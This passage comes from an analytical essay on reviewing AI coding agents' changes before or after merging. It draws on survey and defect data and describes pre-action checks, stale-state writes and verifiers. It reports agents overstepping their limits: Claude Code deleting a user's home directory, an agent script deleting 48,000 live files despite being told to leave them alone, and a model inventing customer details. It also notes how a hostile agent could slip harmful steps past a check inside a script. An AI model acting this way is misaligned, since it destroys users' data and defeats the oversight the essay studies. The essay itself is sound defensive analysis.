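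Review also spreads knowledge of the code. Rigby and Bird counted the files each developer had changed, then added the files they had only reviewed. Reviewing increased the number of files a typical developer knew about by 66% to 150%, depending on the project. Review after merging could presumably do the same, if people read the commits.

### When developers accept committing first

Kudrjavets and Rastogi surveyed 75 developers in September and October 2022, 39 from industry and 36 from open source, for *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). They wanted to know whether projects should return to commit-then-review. Most projects had abandoned it by then, but engineers still complained about waiting hours or days for someone to approve a one-line fix.

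Among the industry developers, 64% thought committing first could speed up their work and 46% thought it could make them happier in their jobs. The shares were lower among the open-source developers, at 48% and 24%. Even so, 92% of the industry group and 94% of the open-source group considered review itself valuable. All of the open-source developers and 82% of those in industry refused to trade security for speed.

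The survey also asked when an engineer might commit code with no review at all. The two most widely accepted reasons were the project's needs and the engineer's seniority. Among industry developers, 56% accepted the project's needs as a reason, as did 41% of open-source developers. Kudrjavets and Rastogi give the example of a broken build that is holding up the whole project. If an engineer has a likely fix, waiting hours for approval may do more harm than a second mistake would.

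The paper recommends that projects consider commit-then-review where most engineers are experienced, know the product well and can judge which changes need a second opinion. It warns that deciding who qualifies could divide a team, and that people who get used to committing freely may stop asking for review even on large changes.

Developers of the FreeBSD operating system also took part in the survey. According to a 2015 book that Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite, the project's committers had to get at least one other person to review any "nontrivial" change before committing it. But the committer decided what counted as nontrivial, so an experienced developer could commit without review at will.

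A rule requiring review before merging can also fail. Kudrjavets and Rastogi have seen senior engineers in industry approve each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". Such a team's records would show every change as reviewed even though no reviewer had read the code, so any comparison of the two orders that relies on records alone will count these approvals as reviews before merging.

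The survey is small and measures opinions. Respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and a few open-source projects, so they may share the researchers' views more than developers in general do. Still, enthusiasts and doubters largely agreed that committing before review requires experienced people and a good reason.

### What carries over to agents

All of this evidence concerns human developers, including the simulations, which modelled human teams. A company that lets agents merge code could take Apache as a precedent for reviewing that code after it is merged. Whether the precedent applies depends on why late review worked at Apache, and not all of the reasons hold when agents write the code.

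The most obvious difference between human developers and AI agents is speed. Apache's developers together made about nine commits a day, so if the first comment on a bad commit arrived after three hours, about one other commit had landed in the meantime. An agent that merges a change every ten minutes would have added 18 in that time, some of them built on the mistake, which would leave much more to untangle.

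But a faster pipeline also changes how much early review slows the work. If another model reviews each change in two minutes, the engineers' main complaint about early review largely goes away. Waiting for a human reviewer becomes harder to bear, because an agent that can produce six changes an hour would pile up 144 of them while waiting a day for the first approval. Late review will therefore look most attractive where agents write the code and people review it, but mistakes also have the most time to spread there.

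Late review kept pace at Apache partly because committers also reviewed code, so each new committer added a reader. An agent adds code but no human readers. Apache had about 270 commits a month, of which about 22 drew a reply. With ten times the commits and the same rate of problems, reviewers would need to catch about 220 a month. The busiest Apache reviewers each took part in about 13 late reviews a month, so the project would need about 17 people working at that rate. FreeBSD did handle roughly ten times as many commits as Apache, but it was a far larger project with more people to review them.

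High volume doesn't justify asking people to approve everything in advance, either. Anthropic's paid testers got worse at refusing dangerous commands as they handled more requests. Model reviewers can keep up with the volume, but one built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes. If nobody on the team wrote the code and people stop reading it because there is too much, the company also loses the shared knowledge that Rigby and Bird measured.

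The size of each change is easier to control. Late reviewers in the open-source projects typically looked at 12 to 35 changed lines, and the projects insisted that each change be small, complete and independent of the others. In the models of Rigby and colleagues, doubling a change from 17 lines to 34 lengthened its review by 1.8 hours. A company can likewise tell its agents to split their work and reject changes over a certain length. It may need to set a low limit, because the median developer in the 2022 survey would accept up to 800 lines, more than 20 times the size of the changes that Apache's reviewers were used to.

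When Apache or FreeBSD let someone commit before review, the project was trusting that person's record. A developer who has done careful work for three years will probably do careful work next month. In the projects with late review, the median author of a reviewed commit had been with the project for 558 to 1,269 days. For changes that went through early review, the median across the six projects ranged from 275 to 564 days.

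An agent's track record belongs to a particular model with particular instructions and tools. If the company replaces the model, the old record is only a loose guide to how the new one will perform. An agent can build a record much faster than a person, perhaps making a thousand merges in a few weeks, but a clean record of that length can't rule out rare failures or reveal silent ones. The record is also most informative about tasks like those the agent has already done.

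Agents are also more likely than human committers to repeat one another's mistakes. Human committers have different habits and blind spots, while twenty copies of one model, working from the same instructions, may all misread the same sentence. A company that lets one copy commit before review has therefore in effect let all of them do so. FreeBSD also trusted committers to recognise which of their own changes needed a second reader, but an agent that wrongly believes a deletion is routine will also wrongly believe that the deletion needs no review.

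The accidental testing in Baum's simulation depends on colleagues who notice faults and report them. Human developers still do this when they share code with agents, but the benefit is less certain if most of the colleagues are agents. An agent that hits a faulty function might report it, or it might write a workaround, leaving the fault in place with new code on top. The false figures Singh and Pawar describe became harder to find in much the same way, as later agents built on them. A company that wants its agents to serve as testers would have to instruct them to report faults and check that they do.

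Developers may test a shared function by accident because they run it dozens of times a day, but none of them runs a monthly script that deletes old customer records. The billing program uses the script's results, but it raises no error when subscribers are missing, so it wouldn't reveal that the script had deleted the wrong ones.

Reviewing code after a merge also relies on the merge being reversible, which it usually is. Version control keeps the earlier code, so Apache could remove a commit that a core developer vetoed. Most users got Apache's web server through periodic releases, which left time to find a bad commit before it affected them. For those users, a review between the commit and the release was still a pre-action check.

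The same is true of an agent's merge if the company doesn't deploy it until someone has reviewed it. Reviewing after the merge then protects customers as well as reviewing before it, provided the reviewers are equally good. If each merge deploys automatically, customers lose that protection, and Baum and colleagues recommend reviewing first in that case. Reversing the merge restores the old script but not any rows the new one has deleted.

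## Defects in code merged without review

A lot of code is merged with no recorded review, although the comparison between early and late review assumes that someone eventually reviews it. Comparing this code's later defects with those of similar reviewed code gives a rough estimate of the detection rate in the cost formula. If the unreviewed code has twice as many defects, reviewers are presumably catching about half of the defects in the code they review.

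In most of the studies below, "unreviewed" means that the researchers found no record of a review before the merge, so someone may still have read the code afterwards. Code that nobody ever read is harder to identify. For example, someone may have read the Apache commits that drew no reply.

### Human code with and without review

McIntosh and colleagues (2014) compared components, which are roughly directories of code, within the same programs. They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for graphical applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, toolkits for scientific visualisation and medical imaging. For each component, they calculated the share of changes that someone had reviewed and counted the defects found after release. Components with a smaller share of reviewed changes tended to have more defects, by up to an estimated two. Components whose reviews had few participants also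 had more, by up to five.

Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, compared individual commits instead. They classified 87,197 commits from part of the Android operating system, the office suite LibreOffice and the numerical software Scilab. They counted a commit as reviewed if they could link it to a record in the project's review tool showing at least one reviewer other than the author. To find the commits that introduced bugs, they traced each line changed by a bug fix back to the commit that had last modified it.

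| Project | Unreviewed commits that introduced a bug | Reviewed commits that introduced a bug | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 26.2% of 31,761 | 5.1% of 1,602 | 3.98 |
| LibreOffice | 5.6% of 45,763 | 2.8% of 5,337 | 2.08 |
| Scilab | 11.2% of 134 | 5.2% of 2,499 | 2.20 |

An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of introducing a bug were twice as high without review. The Android figure of 3.98 is doubtful because the paper's counts give 6.7, but both numbers mean the odds were higher without review. If review were the only cause of the difference, it would be preventing about half of the bug-introducing commits at LibreOffice and Scilab and about 80% at Android.

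The size of the changes doesn't explain the gap at LibreOffice or Scilab, where the reviewed commits were somewhat larger than the unreviewed ones. The labels are less reliable, though, because a commit reviewed by email or after it was made would be labeled unreviewed. The method also misses any bug that nobody reported and fixed. McIntosh and colleagues had also considered Android and LibreOffice, but left them out because many reviews had no link to a bug report.

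Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reran the coverage study's analysis in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* and couldn't confirm that review measures predicted defects, even with the original Qt data. They also applied the analysis to Google's Chrome browser, but left out ITK because only 24 of its components had any defects. Models without review measures fit as well as models with them, or better. Earlier defects and the amount of recent change to a component predicted later defects much more reliably. Krutauz and colleagues discussed the result with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more of the variation than the traditional ones.

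The instability comes from correlated measures. A component that changes a lot has more reviews, more reviewers, more discussion and more defects. If two of these measures are nearly interchangeable, the analyst has to drop one before fitting the model, and the estimated effect of the remaining one then includes the effect of the other. Krutauz and colleagues found that the apparent influence of review depended heavily on such choices and changed from one release to the next.

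The replication hardly tests whether any review is better than none, which is what Bavota and Russo compared. Chrome requires a review of every change, and most of the measures describe how thorough the review was, such as the length of the discussion or whether the reviewers rushed. The result therefore weakens the claim that more thorough review prevents defects.

### Why the records can't settle the cause

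Developers don't choose at random which changes to review. Suppose a team makes 1,000 risky changes, 20% of which contain a bug, and 1,000 routine changes, 5% of which do. The team reviews only the risky ones, and its reviewers catch half of the bugs. The reviewed changes then have a bug rate of 10% and the unreviewed ones 5%. Comparing these two rates would suggest that review doubles the bug rate, although it halved the rate among the risky changes.

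The bias can also exaggerate the effect of skipping review. A team with time to review its code probably has time to test it, and a developer who skips review may be rushing in other ways. If a project reviews more of its code each year, its unreviewed commits will be older on average, so users have had longer to find the bugs in them. Any of these could explain part of the gap that Bavota and Russo found.

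Researchers can adjust for what they can measure, such as the size of a change or a file's history. Krutauz and colleagues also fitted Bayesian networks, which model which measures depend on which others, and found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. Review may therefore do nothing, or it may help in ways that the measures don't capture, since a count of comments treats a comment about a serious flaw the same as one about a variable name.

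My reading of "risky code attracts more review" applies to both halves of this evidence.

It could have hidden a real benefit in the Qt and Chrome data and could mean that the gaps at Android, LibreOffice and Scilab understate what review achieves.

### How much of agents' code people review

Most of the evidence on agents comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 2,807 fairly popular projects. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. Today's agents are far more capable, so their defect rates may be quite different.

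Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61.4% of these pull requests had no recorded review and another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents. About 84% therefore had no recorded human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) incorrectly cites 61.4% as the share without a human review.

Both figures include unmerged pull requests. Projects merged 24,014 of the 33,596, according to the counts in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026). Even if none of the unmerged pull requests were reviewed, at least 46% of the merged ones must have had no review, and at least 78% must have had no recorded human review.

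Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read it and silently approved it. Silent approval can be common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where about half of all pull requests received a human approval with no written comment.

Whether a pull request gets reviewed seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote the code. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, 28.9% of agents' pull requests and 34.5% of people's had no recorded review, and the share with some human participation was nearly the same (30.1% and 30.8%). In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects projects where little of the agents' code is reviewed.

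*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) averages the rates by project so that a few very busy projects don't dominate. On average, a project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests and 30.5% of its people's without human review. But only about a quarter of the agents' pull requests involved any person other than the author. Someone who tells an agent what to write and then approves the result has reviewed it in a sense, but may share the misunderstanding behind any mistake in it.

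Reviewers also seldom changed anything. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. In 15.4% of them, a reviewer asked for revisions or added corrections before the merge. Another 79.1% showed no sign of either, and the rest were unclear. Reviewers intervened in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests but only one of Codex's 167. These figures count only visible intervention, so they don't distinguish a careful review that found nothing to correct from no review at all.

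### Defects in agents' code after the merge

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents tried to fix bugs in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for known kinds of problem, on each project before and after the merge. The agents' changes introduced 1,190 new issues, concentrated in 190 (about 16%) of the pull requests. One change by Cursor accounted for 233 of them.

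Most of the issues were maintainability problems, such as duplicated text or overly complicated functions. Only 48 were bugs, and 23 of those were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program. SonarQube cannot check whether a change does what its author intended, so it would not flag a script that deletes the wrong customers. Cynthia and colleagues also had no human comparison group. They didn't separate reviewed changes from unreviewed ones, so their results show that defects reach the shared code but not whether review would have stopped them.

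Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did have a human comparison group. They looked for pull requests that fixed a mistake in an earlier one within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. To decide whether a fix corrected the earlier change, they had a model judge each pair, after checking the model against human labels. Of the merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a later fix that touched the same file, but only 4.5% had one that corrected the agent's own change, so a shared file is weak evidence that the earlier change was defective.

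The comparison with humans used only merges from the same period, 2,012 by agents and 4,063 by humans. Of these, 3.68% of the agents' merges and 2.34% of the humans' needed a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The gap is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges, and whether that is tolerable may depend on how easy the fixes are.

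The count leaves out fixes made after 30 days, fixes in other files and mistakes that nobody noticed. It also makes a project that reviews its code after merging look worse than one that never reviews it, because the first project will find and fix more mistakes. Agents opened about 70% of the fixes to their own merges, and part of the gap could come from agents being quicker than people to submit a fix.

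Kraishan instead measured how often someone reversed a change within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Codex and Devin were in the opposite order for follow-up fixes, where Codex had the highest rate of the five agents, at 5.5%, and Devin had 3.7%.

The reversal figures are probably the weaker of the two. Kraishan searched the history of each pull request's most-changed file for commits whose messages described a reversal, so some of those commits may have reversed a different change to the same file. The human baseline also comes from 810 projects that contained only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. Codex alone contributed 17,756 to the analysis, so at least 8,000 of Codex's pull requests came from projects with no human baseline. If those projects rarely review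 code, they may also rarely notice mistakes, so a low reversal rate could mean that the code was good or that mistakes went unnoticed.

*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared how much evidence of testing came with agent and human changes. It matched 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects, written within 90 days of each other and as similar in size as possible. The paper's tool found that agent changes lacked evidence of checking less often than human changes did, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points across the four kinds of evidence it assessed. Dautovi and Wu had expected agent changes to lack such evidence more often.

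Dautovi and Wu make clear that this result deserves little weight. They required the tool to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time, but it agreed only 4% to 60% of the time. The two human raters also barely agreed with each other. Agents linked their changes to a reported issue in 29.7% of cases, compared with 11.6% for humans, and this tidier presentation may have influenced the model that did most of the judging. The simpler counts are more trustworthy. Agents included tests in 32.5% of their pull requests, compared with 23.7% for humans. But a test that an agent writes for its own code can repeat the agent's mistake, and the study didn't track whether the code later failed.

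### Whether less review means more defects in agents' code

Agents may have a higher defect rate because they write worse code, so a more useful way to judge whether missing review is to blame is to compare agents' changes that had more review with those that had less. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did this in two ways and got opposite results. Across all projects, agent merges that later needed a fix had slightly fewer review comments and shorter reviews than those that didn't. Among merges in the same project that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix.

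Both could be true. Projects that review carefully may have fewer defects overall, while within each project the difficult changes attract the most comments and still cause the most defects. The second pattern reflects the same bias as the earlier example, where a team reviewed only its risky changes, so it does not show that review comments cause bugs.

The most direct evidence comes from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which tracked individual lines of code merged between May 2025 and May 2026 in 182 projects outside the AIDev studies. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines, compared with 2.7% of people's. For each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, later commits changed or removed its agents' lines about 6% faster, relative to its human-written lines.

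This is weak evidence for reviewing agents' code. The confidence interval nearly includes no effect, and all the project characteristics together explained just 6% of the variation between projects. The measure in this part of the analysis also counts every later change to a line, including new features, so some of the extra activity may be unrelated to defects. Projects that merge without review may also be less careful in other ways.

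The company studied by He and colleagues set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer by using AI, and its human reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

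Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, so the company had mostly changed reviewers rather than stopped reviewing. The results may show that AI reviewers can replace some human review without an obvious drop in quality. But the measures are coarse and miss outages and slow deterioration. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold while pull requests in general grew 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

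A company with busy agents could get a better answer from an experiment on changes that are easy to reverse, reviewing a random half before merging and merging the rest unreviewed. If 3.68% of unreviewed changes need a fix and review halves that rate, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 1,240 changes in each group. An agent that merges a change every ten minutes would fill both groups in under three weeks. The company would have to check both groups equally thoroughly for defects, for example by auditing every change a month later. A third group, reviewed only after merging, would show how much of the benefit remains when review happens later, though telling it apart from early review would probably take many more changes.

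## Checks before the action

The records of merged code don't show which changes were defective or whether a review would have stopped them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding what each action should do before it is executed. *Look Before You Leap*, by Asaad Althoubi, does this for shell commands and file edits, which coding agents perform constantly.

### Admit, refuse or abstain

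The check in Althoubi's experiments is a small fixed program that runs after the agent proposes an action and before the action is executed. It reads the proposed action and the local environment, such as the installed programs or the current contents of a file, and uses no language model.

For a shell command, the check passes it to the shell's parser, which reports malformed commands without running them. The check then looks up whether the named program exists on the machine and compares the command's options with a list from the program's help text. A command that doesn't parse or names a missing program cannot work, so the check rejects it. An option missing from the list is only suspicious, because the list may be incomplete. For example, the search tool `grep` accepts both `--color` and `--colour`, so a list without the British spelling would make a valid command look wrong.

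When the evidence is ambiguous, the check can abstain and give no verdict. The paper's default is then to run a command, perhaps with a warning, but block an edit. Anyone installing such a check needs to know which default it uses, because "abstain" sounds equally cautious in both cases.

Because Althoubi fixed the intended effect in advance, every trial had one of three outcomes. In a success, the action has the intended effect. In a clean failure, the check blocks the action or the action doesn't take effect, and the agent learns that it failed. In a silent failure, the action takes effect in the wrong place and raises no error.

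After a clean failure, the file or database is unchanged and the agent has a message it can use to correct the action and try again. A silent failure changes the state without giving anyone a reason to check it. Even if the damage is small and easy to reverse, such as one overwritten line in a file under version control, the agent continues as though the step had worked, and the exposure time lasts until somebody notices.

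### Catching invalid commands

Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from tldr, a collection of human-written examples, and generated 1,986 invalid commands of each of four kinds: those with a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an unsupported long option, or an unsupported short option. The full set had 9,930 commands for 482 tools.

| Tests used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
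|---|---|---|
| Parser and program lookup | 50.0% | 0% |
| Those two and long options only | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All tests | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All tests, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms from the full check were real options missing from the extracted lists. The ambiguous ones have a single dash followed by several letters, which could be one option or several run together. Once the check has read a tool's help text, it takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds, so the terms in the cost formula for running the check and waiting for it are both close to zero.

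The detection rates follow largely from how Althoubi built the test. Half of the invalid commands had the faults that the parser and the program lookup detect, and Althoubi used the same parser and lookup to confirm that those commands were invalid. The unsupported options were absent from the help text, and the check takes its list of supported options from that same text. The check missed no errors by abstaining, because none of the planted errors involved an option with a single dash and several letters. The false-alarm rate is more informative because the valid commands came from people.

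Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, far more than a working agent would produce. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, then in every 1,000 commands the abstaining check would catch about 19 of the 20 invalid ones and flag about 69 of the 980 valid ones, so nearly four in five of its alarms would be false. Even 2% may be too high, since all 42 commands that Althoubi tried from a Claude model were valid.

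The paper therefore recommends blocking a command that fails the parser or the program lookup, but only warning about a suspicious option. This seems right, although both blocking tests can make mistakes in a live session. The program lookup misses aliases and shell functions, which are user-defined shortcuts, and the parser rejects fragments of an unfinished command.

### A file that moves by one line

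The editing experiment used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi first wrote the correct final version of each file, then expressed the edit in several formats, and then changed the original file by reindenting it or by adding or removing lines above the edit. This mimics a file changing after an agent reads it but before the agent's edit is applied.

Suppose the company's monthly clean-up script contains these lines, and an agent wants to compress the archive:

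```
40  rows = find_inactive(cutoff)
41  rows = drop_subscribers(rows)
42  archive(rows)
43  delete(rows)
```

The agent proposes to replace line 42 with `archive(rows, compress=True)`. A reviewer compares the proposal with the file and approves it. Before the edit is applied, a colleague adds a comment at the top of the file, which moves the existing code down one line. Line 42 is now the line that excludes paying subscribers from `rows`, and the edit overwrites it. The script runs without an error, but it archives the rows twice and deletes the paying subscribers along with everyone else.

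The agent can instead quote the code it is replacing. The pipeline then searches the current file for `archive(rows)`, finds it on line 43 and changes the right line. If the colleague had rewritten that line as well, the search would find nothing and the agent would get an error without changing the file. The search repeats the check when the edit is applied, so the agent doesn't rely on a line number that may be out of date since it last read the file.

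| How the edit finds its place | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

After a one-line shift, line-number edits corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that named a whole function went wrong 12.7% of the time even when the file hadn't changed, because two functions in a file can share a name. The zeros in the table for edits that quote code depend on refusing an edit when the quoted code appears more than once. Taking the first match instead produced silent errors in about 2% of cases. For edits that change several places at once, approximate matching was silently wrong 39.3% of the time.

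Althoubi's guarded method requires the edit to quote a minimum amount of code. It applies the edit if that code appears exactly once, ignoring spacing if necessary. Otherwise it finds the two closest matches and accepts the better one only if its similarity score is at least 0.90 and exceeds the other's by 0.20. If neither test is met, it rejects the edit. In 8,320 trials, this method made one silent error.

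The guarded method also refused many edits that would have worked. On changed files, it applied 51% of single edits correctly, against 98% for approximate matching. For every 100 such edits, the company gives up about 47 immediate successes to avoid about two silent errors, so the guard is worthwhile if one silent error is worse than roughly 20 retries. An agent can usually retry with very little work by rereading the file and quoting it again, so most companies should accept the tradeoff for code that matters.

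### When the state changes after the check

Programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to agents and includes changes made by either an attacker or an unrelated process. Agents are prone to this problem because a model takes time to choose each action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes it in agents that use a web browser, where the page can change while the model decides, and the click lands on whatever is there by then. The browser has no single operation that checks whether a condition still holds and clicks only if it does.

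Many databases do have such an operation. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using it on sixteen actions, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access. For each harmful change that could happen between the agent's read and write, they created a matching harmless change. For example, a failed validation makes it wrong to release a data snapshot, but a new audit log entry does not.

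Zheng and colleagues forced another program's change to occur after a separate check but before the write. The check did not reduce unsafe writes, which occurred in 45.5% of trials with or without it. That rate equals the share of scripted conditions that were harmful (five of eleven), so every harmful change got through.

That is the worst case, though. In another test, up to sixteen programs made changes at random times while the agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds before acting. Without a check, up to 66.0% of write attempts were unsafe. Checking just before the write cut this to at most 0.2%. A separate check is therefore nearly sufficient when it runs milliseconds before the action, but it protects much less when days pass between approval and action, unless the pipeline checks again.

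To close the gap completely, the condition has to be part of the write. One option is to give each record a version number that rises whenever the record changes, and to let the write succeed only if the number is still the one the agent read. In the scripted trials, this stopped every harmful change but also blocked 80% of the harmless ones, because a customer's new phone number would block the deletion just as a new order would. The alternative is to write the requirement into the command, such as "delete this customer only if the last order is still before 2019". In the same trials, this stopped all the harmful changes and none of the harmless ones.

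The version number is only useful if the scaffold records it. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number and it happened to match the changed record. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. There were no unsafe writes under the same conditions when they used the number the scaffold had recorded at the time of reading.

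Writing out the requirement has a different weakness, since somebody must think of it first. Zheng and colleagues prepared five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, and all five passed the check. One involved deleting a file record after an entry in another table had begun to refer to it. The company's subscriber records are exposed in the same way because the payments are in a separate table.

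Adding a lookup in the other table helped only if the new entry was already complete when the deletion started. When the two operations overlapped, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials, because the database could answer the lookup from a snapshot taken before the entry was complete. Requiring both programs to take the same lock before proceeding fixed the problem and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The lock works only if the program that adds the entries takes it too, so the company would have to change the subscription software as well as the agent.

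### The argument for checking first

*Look Before You Leap* argues for checking first because later checks miss some silent failures, refusals are easy to recover from, and later checks are resource-intensive. The conclusion holds for the checks in the paper, but the reasons are weaker than they look.

Any repair process that waits for an error message will miss silent failures. A late check can still catch them if it inspects the result whether or not an error was reported. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes such a check, a read-only query that reports whether the intended effect has happened or whether the evidence is inconclusive. Althoubi's own experiment found its silent failures by comparing the edited file with the intended one. A working pipeline doesn't have the intended file, but if an edit quotes the code it replaces, a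 late check has much the same evidence as an early one.

The cost comparison is between a program that runs in milliseconds and test suites, human reviewers and a second model, so it mostly reflects the difference between simple checks and elaborate ones. A program could also reread a file just after an edit in about the same time. If two checks are equally quick and equally good, the cost formula still usually favours the early one here, because the wait is a few milliseconds and a capable agent can correct its own command.

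How well an agent recovers from a refusal depends partly on the information it receives about why it was blocked. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations for a block when no retry was safe. The models tried the unsafe action again after 48.2% of refusals when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 26.6% when they were shown the current data, 5.2% when they were also told that a precondition had failed, and 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and which value broke it.

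Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two small open models on simulated airline and shop customer service, with a verifier that could reject each action and send it back with a reason. They report that agents went on to complete the task after about 21% of rejections in the best setting and almost none in the worst.

Those figures make rejections look worse than they were. Among runs with a verifier, the agents completed only 21.3% of tasks even when nothing went wrong, and 18.7% when the verifier rejected something but no other error occurred. The runs with rejections may also have been harder, so the verifier may not have caused even this 2.6-point difference. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error did much worse, at 7.7%.

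In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both correctly and within the rules, even though the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in their survey, but they caution that it rests on a single study and needs replication. Today's best models are much stronger than the two that Sah and colleagues tested and may recover far more often after an action is blocked.

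The larger of the two models broke the rules mostly by inventing customer details. When one simulated customer hesitated to identify himself, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The request was well formed, and the test system accepted it. Sah and colleagues suggest a stricter check that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. This would still be a fixed program that takes little compute, but it would need a record of the whole conversation as well as the text of the action.

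### Well-formed actions that do the wrong thing

Althoubi's check ignores whether an action is wise, so a ruinous command can pass it. Willison (2025) quotes a case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The last item is the user's entire home directory. The command parses, `rm` exists and both options are real, so all three tests would pass. A different early check that blocks deletions outside the project's folder could easily have stopped it.

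The paper also assumes that the agent may make mistakes but won't try to get around the check. A hostile agent could put harmful steps in a file called `tidy.py` and run `python tidy.py`, which would pass the same tests. Althoubi says such an agent calls for a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what a command can reach. But an honest agent can also write a script whose effects aren't visible in the command that runs it.

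A developer reported a case like this in September 2026. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the fullest account. The developer had asked Claude Code to update a mirror, a copy of a software project where the agent could test its repairs. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

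The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. Its log listed 55,550 deletions, of which the developer attributes 7,332 to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. The developer says the deletions took 103 seconds. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

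According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to leave the working files alone, and the first ten of eleven repair jobs had gone well. The damage included the project's local Git store, which should have made recovery possible. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no current copy elsewhere.

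All of this, including the file counts, the split between mirror and live files, and the explanation involving junctions, comes from the developer who lost the files. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* uses the word "allegedly" and notes that the original Reddit post is gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* omits that caution but cites only TechRadar, so it adds no confirmation. Antipov says that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the case is useful even as a hypothetical.

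If the account is right, this agent was mistaken rather than hostile, and Althoubi's check is meant for mistaken agents. Its script would probably have passed the check anyway, because it was valid enough to run. For file operations, the paper suggests confirming that a path exists and that the agent can write to it, but both were true of the live files. A human reviewer would have had good reason to approve a request to delete the old mirror, since that was a sensible way to do what the developer had asked.

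To stop the deletion, a check would have had to read both the script and the command that started it. It would also have needed the state of the disk, because the same script would have been harmless in a folder without junctions. For each file, it would have had to work out the real location and refuse to delete it if that location was outside the mirror.

A trial run that only listed the files might have been enough. The list would have had 55,550 entries, more than seven times the 7,332 that the mirror accounted for, and a reviewer who knew roughly how big the mirror was could have noticed. But the trial run would have had to treat junctions exactly as the deletion did. A careful programmer might well have written it to skip them, in which case it would have listed only the mirror's own files and the reviewer would have approved the deletion.

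Even an accurate list can go out of date if another program adds a junction before the deletion starts. The safest place for the location test is therefore inside the deletion code, immediately before it deletes each file. But the agent wrote that code, so protection would depend on the agent including the test, unless something outside the script limited which folders it could touch. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for this purpose, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux.

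## Checks after the action, and undoing it

A reviewer would have struggled to judge the deletion script before it ran on the developer's disk, but afterwards anyone who opened the project folder could see that the files were gone. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to argue for letting an agent's action run, showing a person the result and undoing the action if the person objects. For actions that nobody can undo, it proposes limiting in advance how much damage the agent can do.

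### The case for acting first

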